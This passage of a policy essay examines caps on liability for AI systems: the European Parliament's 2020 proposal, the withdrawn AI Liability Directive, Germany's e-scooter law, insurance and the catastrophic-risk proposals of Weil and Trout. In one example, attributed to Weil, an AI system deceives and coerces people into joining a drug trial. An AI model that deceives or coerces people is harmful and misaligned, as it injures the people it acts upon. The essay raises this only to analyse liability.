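One operation can also harm many people. Antunes pointed out that the number of people affected is one of the Parliament's own criteria for deciding whether a system is high-risk, yet recital 16 bases the ceiling on harm to one person. He gave the example of cyberattacks on systems that control traffic or supply water, electricity or healthcare. He accepted that compulsory insurance requires maximum amounts, but suggested raising them in steps with the number of likely victims. Portuguese law already sets different maximums for individual and collective transport,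 and German law has its own formula for coaches.

The comparison is even weaker for backend operators. If a faulty update makes a thousand vehicles brake suddenly on the same morning, the accidents resemble those caused by a defective product series more than a single car crash. The text does not define "operation", so it is unclear whether one cap would cover all thousand accidents or each would have its own. At EUR 2 million per operation, the backend operator's maximum liability for injuries could be either EUR 2 million or EUR 2 billion.

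Another problem with the comparison is that EU law no longer allows a cap on product liability, so there is no figure to compare the operator's cap with. One can still argue that a single operation usually causes less harm in total than a defective product line, but this doesn't determine how high the cap should be, and the operator would have a low cap while the manufacturer had none.

### Compensation funds for the largest accidents

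The European Parliament expected that the damage from some accidents would far exceed the caps. In recital 22, it encouraged member states to set up temporary special compensation funds for these cases and to publicise the conditions for claiming. A fund could also help people harmed by a dangerous system that was not yet in the annex and therefore not yet insured.

None of this would have given victims a right to payment. Member states could decline to create a fund, and the recital does not specify who would finance one. The recital also refers only to compensation that exceeds the caps "significantly". Under the per-event reading, three people who each lost EUR 1 million would together be EUR 1 million short, which might be too little to prompt a government to act.

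This was a retreat from 2017, when members had imagined standing funds with contributions from the industry. Voss explained the change in his draft for the European Parliament. He thought publicly funded schemes would burden taxpayers unnecessarily and expected the insurance market to develop suitable cover. He added that governments could create a temporary fund after a disaster on the scale of a large terrorist attack, as they had before. The final resolution kept his opposition to an EU fund paid for with public money, but members were less confident about insurers, fearing that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market would produce uniform policies with disproportionately high premiums.

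Antunes objected that the proposal sacrificed compensation for collective harm to make individual harm insurable. For high-risk systems, he proposed that operators finance social security or an independent fund, which would pay victims directly. Victims would not have to establish who was liable, and the operators and other responsible parties could argue about that among themselves afterwards. Voss's objection about taxpayers does not apply to a fund financed by operators. However, such a fund would have to set contributions for risks on which there is little data, a difficulty insurers also face.

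### The Commission's alternative and its withdrawal

Before responding with legislation, the Commission asked the public about strict liability and compulsory insurance for AI. Antunes (2023), in *Non-contractual liability applicable to artificial intelligence*, reports that 233 organisations and individuals answered the question between October 2021 and January 2022. Most groups of respondents favoured harmonised strict liability, but most business associations and large companies opposed it.

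The AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in September 2022 kept liability based on fault. It would have made fault claims easier to prove in three ways:

- Courts could order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems.
- If a defendant disobeyed such an order, the court would presume a breach of the duty of care.
- Under certain conditions, the court would also presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did.

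The Commission rejected a general presumption of fault, which the Parliament had wanted even for ordinary AI systems. It postponed the question of strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review five years after the deadline for national implementation.

The directive contained no cap and left the amount of compensation to national law. In Germany, a victim who succeeded under section 823 would have recovered the full loss, so the cyclist hit by the neglected robot would have been better off than under the Parliament's text. But someone hit by a perfectly maintained robot would have received nothing from its operator unless a national strict liability rule applied. Antunes criticised this dependence on national law because the rules on dangerous activities differ widely between member states, so the directive would not have prevented the fragmentation that the Commission wanted to avoid.

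In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. This left manufacturers subject to the new product liability rules and operators subject to national law.

In summer 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study requested by the Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommended an EU-wide strict liability regime for high-risk systems with a single responsible operator. Under the 2020 text, by contrast, a victim might have to work out which of several frontend and backend operators the regulation covered.

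Bertolini's proposal also covers different systems. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*, it uses the EU AI Act's definition of high risk, which includes software for selecting job applicants and assessing credit. These systems mostly cause financial loss and discrimination, whereas the Parliament modelled its 2020 caps on accidents in public places.

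## Whether liability for AI should be capped

The German government defended its caps in 2001 as a way to keep risks insurable, and that argument at first seems even stronger for AI. An insurer that promised to pay any loss, however large, could neither calculate a premium nor know how much capital to hold. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) therefore includes a bounded maximum loss among its six conditions for an insurable risk. Insurers also have little experience of AI losses. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so past losses are a poor guide to future ones.

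An insurer can limit its own exposure by writing a maximum into the policy, as German motor insurers do for drivers, whose liability for negligence is unlimited. The law can also fix the amount of compulsory cover without limiting what the operator owes, as German law does for nuclear plants. A cap on liability protects the operator's own assets from claims above the policy limit, and that protection needs a separate justification.

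A cap on each operator's liability would also not limit the loss that AI insurers have most reason to fear. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a single defect could lead to claims against many policyholders at once. An insurer that covers them all could owe the capped amount many times over.

Contributors to the same work include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, though they did not have to endorse every claim. The work says that ordinary policies cover most AI risk without mentioning it or pricing it in, and that insurers have begun to add exclusions for it. It mainly proposes shared incident data, common standards and technical testing of AI systems. It predicts that with these measures, insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030.

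### Fairness to a careful operator

Unlimited liability could ruin a company whose delivery robot injures someone, even if the company bought a well-tested robot, maintained it properly and followed every instruction. German road traffic law offers a compromise by capping strict liability but not liability for negligence.

The injured person did nothing wrong either, and did not choose the risk. A cap leaves part of the loss with that person or with others who had no control over the robot. The German government noted in its e-scooter bill before the Bundestag that health insurers usually bear the cost of injuries for which nobody is liable. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites another argument for strict liability, originally from the legal scholar George Fletcher, that people should pay when they expose others to far more risk than they face in return. A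 delivery robot endangers a pedestrian far more than the pedestrian endangers it, whereas two motorists endanger each other about equally.

The compromise also works less well for AI, because negligence is hard to prove when software made the decision and nobody can explain why. Fairness to careful operators does not justify protecting careless ones, so a cap adopted for that reason should at least leave the negligence claim intact. The Parliament's 2020 text did not clearly do this.

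The legal scholar Hein Kötz argued for replacing Germany's separate strict liability statutes with one general clause, and against caps. The first position supports the second. A general clause would cover new hazards, including AI systems, before the legislature had considered them, and nobody can set a sensible cap for a hazard not yet considered. But the clause would create uncertainty, since courts would have to decide which systems are dangerous enough to fall under it.

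### Small firms and innovation

Supporters of caps also worry that unlimited liability would keep small companies out of the market and slow useful technology. AI may benefit many people who never pay for it, and Trout considers this a reason to keep developers' insurance premiums affordable.

However, a cap is a poor way to help small firms. A company with EUR 5 million in assets cannot pay more than that, so a cap of EUR 50 million protects none of its money. A company with EUR 1 billion in assets that causes EUR 100 million in damage saves EUR 50 million under the same cap. A small company does benefit if the cap lowers the amount of insurance it must buy, but the legislature could lower that amount directly.

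Weil (2024) objects in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that relief from liability is a badly targeted subsidy for innovation. If AI development benefits the public, governments can pay for the benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes. A cap gives the largest subsidy to the operators who create the most danger. Suppose two operators have equally useful systems that could each cause damage of EUR 100 million, with a 1 per cent chance for one and a 0.1 per cent chance for the other. A cap of EUR 2 million relieves the more dangerous operator of EUR 980,000 in expected costs and the safer one of only EUR 98,000.

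### What a cap does to precautions

The same figures show how a cap can weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Without a cap, the operator with the 1 per cent risk has an expected cost of EUR 1 million:

1% × EUR 100 million = EUR 1 million

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing EUR 100 million in damage, and a precaution costing EUR 100,000 would halve that risk. Without a cap, the precaution saves the operator EUR 500,000 in expected liability, so it is worth buying. With a cap of EUR 2 million, expected liability is only EUR 20,000, and the precaution saves EUR 10,000. An operator who looks only at liability will not buy it, although it would still reduce the expected damage to society by EUR 500,000. The cap would have to exceed EUR 20 million for the precaution to save this operator more than it costs.

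This calculation leaves out fault-based liability. A court might well find it negligent to save EUR 100,000 by accepting EUR 500,000 in expected harm to others. If victims can prove negligence and their claim for it has no cap, the operator again has a reason to take the precaution. A cap therefore weakens incentives most when the law also excludes the negligence claim or when outsiders cannot tell which precautions were available, and both could happen with AI.

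Negligence law also does little to limit how much of a dangerous activity takes place. A company that runs every robot carefully is not negligent just because it runs 10,000 of them instead of 1,000. Strict liability makes the company pay for the extra accidents. The German government made the same argument about e-scooters.

### The 2026 e-scooter law

The Bundestag adopted the e-scooter bill unchanged on 9 July 2026 (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr*, 2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, approved it on 25 September. The law takes effect on the first day of the quarter after it is promulgated, according to Hesse's *Bundesrat beschließt neue Haftungsregeln für E-Scooter* (2026).

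In the bill before the Bundestag, the government argued that strict liability would make rental companies include accident costs in their business plans. The companies would then add scooters only where the extra benefit exceeded the extra costs of accidents and prevention. These accident costs are considerable, because rental scooters cause a disproportionate share of the damage to third parties although they make up only about 20 per cent of all scooters.

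The Road Traffic Act's caps will also apply to e-scooters. This contradicts the argument in principle, because rental companies can leave losses above the caps out of their plans, but it hardly matters in practice. E-scooters were the main cause of 6,465 accidents in 2023, with total damage of EUR 25.5 million. That is an average of about EUR 3,900 per accident, far below the caps. Even with the additional claims, the government expected annual premiums for private owners, now EUR 25 to EUR 35, to rise by only a few euros.

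An AI system can have the same expected damage as a scooter fleet but a very different pattern of losses. If nearly all of the expected damage comes from a rare accident that costs EUR 100 million, a cap of EUR 2 million leaves the operator with no financial reason to consider about 98 per cent of it. Policymakers should therefore judge whether a cap undermines strict liability by the share of expected damage that lies above the cap. That share is probably tiny for scooters, but nobody yet knows what it is for many AI systems.

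### Limited assets and compulsory insurance

Removing a cap does not help victims if the operator cannot pay. The following table shows how much victims would recover after an accident that causes EUR 100 million of damage, assuming the insurer pays in full and all the operator's assets are available to the victims.

| Rule | Operator with EUR 5 million in assets | Operator with EUR 1 billion in assets |
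| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap of EUR 2 million, fully insured | EUR 2 million | EUR 2 million |
| Cap of EUR 50 million, fully insured | EUR 50 million | EUR 50 million |
| No cap and no insurance | EUR 5 million | EUR 100 million |
| No cap, with EUR 50 million of compulsory insurance | EUR 55 million | EUR 100 million |

For the smaller operator, a high cap with insurance is ten times better for victims than unlimited liability without insurance. Trout defends caps on this ground, arguing that bankruptcy already limits liability, so a cap well above what the liable company could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, is an improvement. But the improvement comes from the insurance, so victims do at least as well if the law requires the same insurance and sets no cap.

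Insurance can also restore the incentive to take precautions. With unlimited liability and no insurance, the smaller operator can lose only its EUR 5 million. Halving the 1 per cent risk therefore saves it EUR 25,000, so it will not spend EUR 100,000 to do so. If it must insure for EUR 50 million, a premium equal to the expected payout is EUR 500,000 a year. An insurer that recognised the precaution could reduce the premium to EUR 250,000, which would save the operator more than the precaution costs.

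The argument depends on that discount. An insurer that cannot tell careful operators from careless ones will charge both the same premium, so an operator will save nothing by taking the precaution. Compulsory insurance could also make operators less careful, because they would no longer pay for the first EUR 5 million of damage themselves. Trout accepts that risk-based premiums and monitoring reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

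### Catastrophic losses

Some AI accidents could cause more damage than a company or its insurer could pay for. Researchers often look to nuclear power for a model, especially the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to the development of the most advanced AI and explains that the Act caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurance now covers about the first USD 500 million, the nuclear companies collectively cover about the next USD 13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

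Trout wants similar rules for developers of advanced AI models. They would be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Victims could sue only the developer, liability would be capped, and insurance would be compulsory. Trout discusses a cap of USD 200 billion, tens of thousands of times the Parliament's cap, and suggests that a much higher one would reduce how much AI developers develop without making them more careful.

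Trout offers no data for this claim, though it is plausible for a company that has already taken every precaution it knows of. Counting the reduced activity as a drawback is also odd. The German government wants strict liability to limit the number of scooters where their accident costs exceed their benefits, and the same reasoning applies to AI development.

Trout's case is stronger on what insurers do before an accident. They would probably have to pool their capacity to cover such large risks, so they would no longer compete for customers by being lenient. They could inspect developers, model possible accidents and fund safety research. American nuclear insurers already inspect plants and share safety recommendations. The nuclear industry's own safety body once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by telling the board about warnings that management had ignored.

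Weil rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so limiting liability may do little harm there. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, and Weil wants developers or their insurers to bear the whole risk so that they have a reason to find out. Developers would have to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough capital itself could not release its model.

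Since no company could pay for the largest catastrophes, Weil would make companies pay for the risk earlier, through punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, and 100 participants suffer harm of USD 100,000 each. The court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing USD 1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe is USD 2 billion, so each participant receives USD 20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

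The proposal has serious practical problems, some of which Weil acknowledges. American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are many times the compensation. Here the award would be 200 times the compensation. The proposal would also do little to deter developers if risky deployments rarely caused smaller accidents that led to lawsuits. If only one in ten such deployments led to a lawsuit, the developer could expect to pay USD 200 million for a risk worth USD 2 billion, and the court would have to multiply the award by ten to make up the difference. Germany would need a more basic legal change, because its courts award damages to compensate victims and do not award punitive damages.

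Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries would make erratic estimates of catastrophes that have not happened, and that developers might respond by spending more on lawyers than on safety. Trout instead proposes compulsory insurance from the state. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts and developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents had predicted. To stop developers from understating risks to lower their own fees, the state could ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee.

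Weil and Trout disagree about caps, but both want strict liability and compulsory insurance, and both want developers to pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Both proposals require someone to estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred. Weil would leave this to a jury after an accident has revealed something about the system, while Trout would have experts do it in advance, which gives developers a clearer price but leaves the experts with less evidence.

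The same difficulty affects any estimate of the subsidy a cap provides. The usual method is to multiply the damage above the cap by its probability. Suppose a nuclear accident would cost USD 100 billion and the industry would pay USD 13.5 billion of it. The subsidy is worth USD 86,500 a year if the annual chance of such an accident is one in a million, and USD 8.65 million a year if it is one in ten thousand. Trout and colleagues point out that the Price-Anderson system has earned the American government a modest net profit. This is weak evidence against a subsidy, because anyone who insures a rare disaster makes money until it happens.

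### Recent bills in the United States

Illinois has considered a bill that would go further than a cap. Senate Bill 3444 would exempt developers of advanced AI models from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety and transparency reports. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists the main thresholds as 100 deaths or serious injuries or USD 1 billion in property damage. The use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons also counts as a critical harm.

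German caps usually still let victims sue for negligence, whereas the Illinois bill would give victims nothing even if they could prove negligence. The bill's threshold would also be perverse, because a negligent developer could be liable for an accident that seriously injured 99 people but not for one that seriously injured 100.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to a Senate committee on 18 February 2026. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought it unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill that would require public safety plans and incident reports and would make developers liable for certain harms to children. A critic quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) cited a poll in which 90 per cent of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question was about a complete exemption,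 so the result is weak evidence about support for a cap.

Recent proposals in Congress would extend liability. Representative Lori Trahan presented the CLAIM Act in October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators from both parties for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported that Democrats, after winning both chambers in November, were preparing further bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability.

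### Alternatives to a fixed cap

A legislature that wants a cap can at least stop it from losing value. Inflation cut the real value of most German caps by more than 40 per cent between 1977 and 1999. Linking a cap to prices or wages would prevent this, but the cap would not keep pace with AI systems that become able to do more damage. Trout and colleagues, for example, contrast an invented refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Tying the amount to a system's capabilities, as Weil proposes for compulsory insurance, would deal with this better, provided regulators can measure the relevant capabilities.

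Compulsory insurance with unlimited liability above the insured amount suits ordinary accidents. Insurers know the most they can lose, victims have a guaranteed source of money, and wealthy operators still pay for the damage they cause. Its weakness is that it cannot fully cover a loss larger than the insurance and the operator's assets combined.

An industry pool could pay part of that excess. AI companies would insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, or the law would divide an insolvent company's remaining liability among the others. Careful companies would then pay for the mistakes of careless ones, which would give companies a reason to monitor each other. But the most advanced AI comes from only a few companies, so one very large loss could exhaust the pool. Catastrophe bonds could raise more money from investors, who lose their capital if a defined disaster occurs. These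 bonds are expensive because investors must put up the full amount in advance. They provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance cover.

Only the state is likely to have enough money to cover the largest losses. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) bases this conclusion on past nuclear disasters but warns of disputes over which AI incidents should qualify for state funding. Governments would probably pay after a catastrophe even if they had not promised to, so a formal scheme at least lets them collect contributions and impose safety conditions beforehand.

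The contributions need to reflect the risk. Trout explains that under Price-Anderson, the government calculated each plant's fee from its maximum power output. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller reactor, but not by running its reactor more safely.
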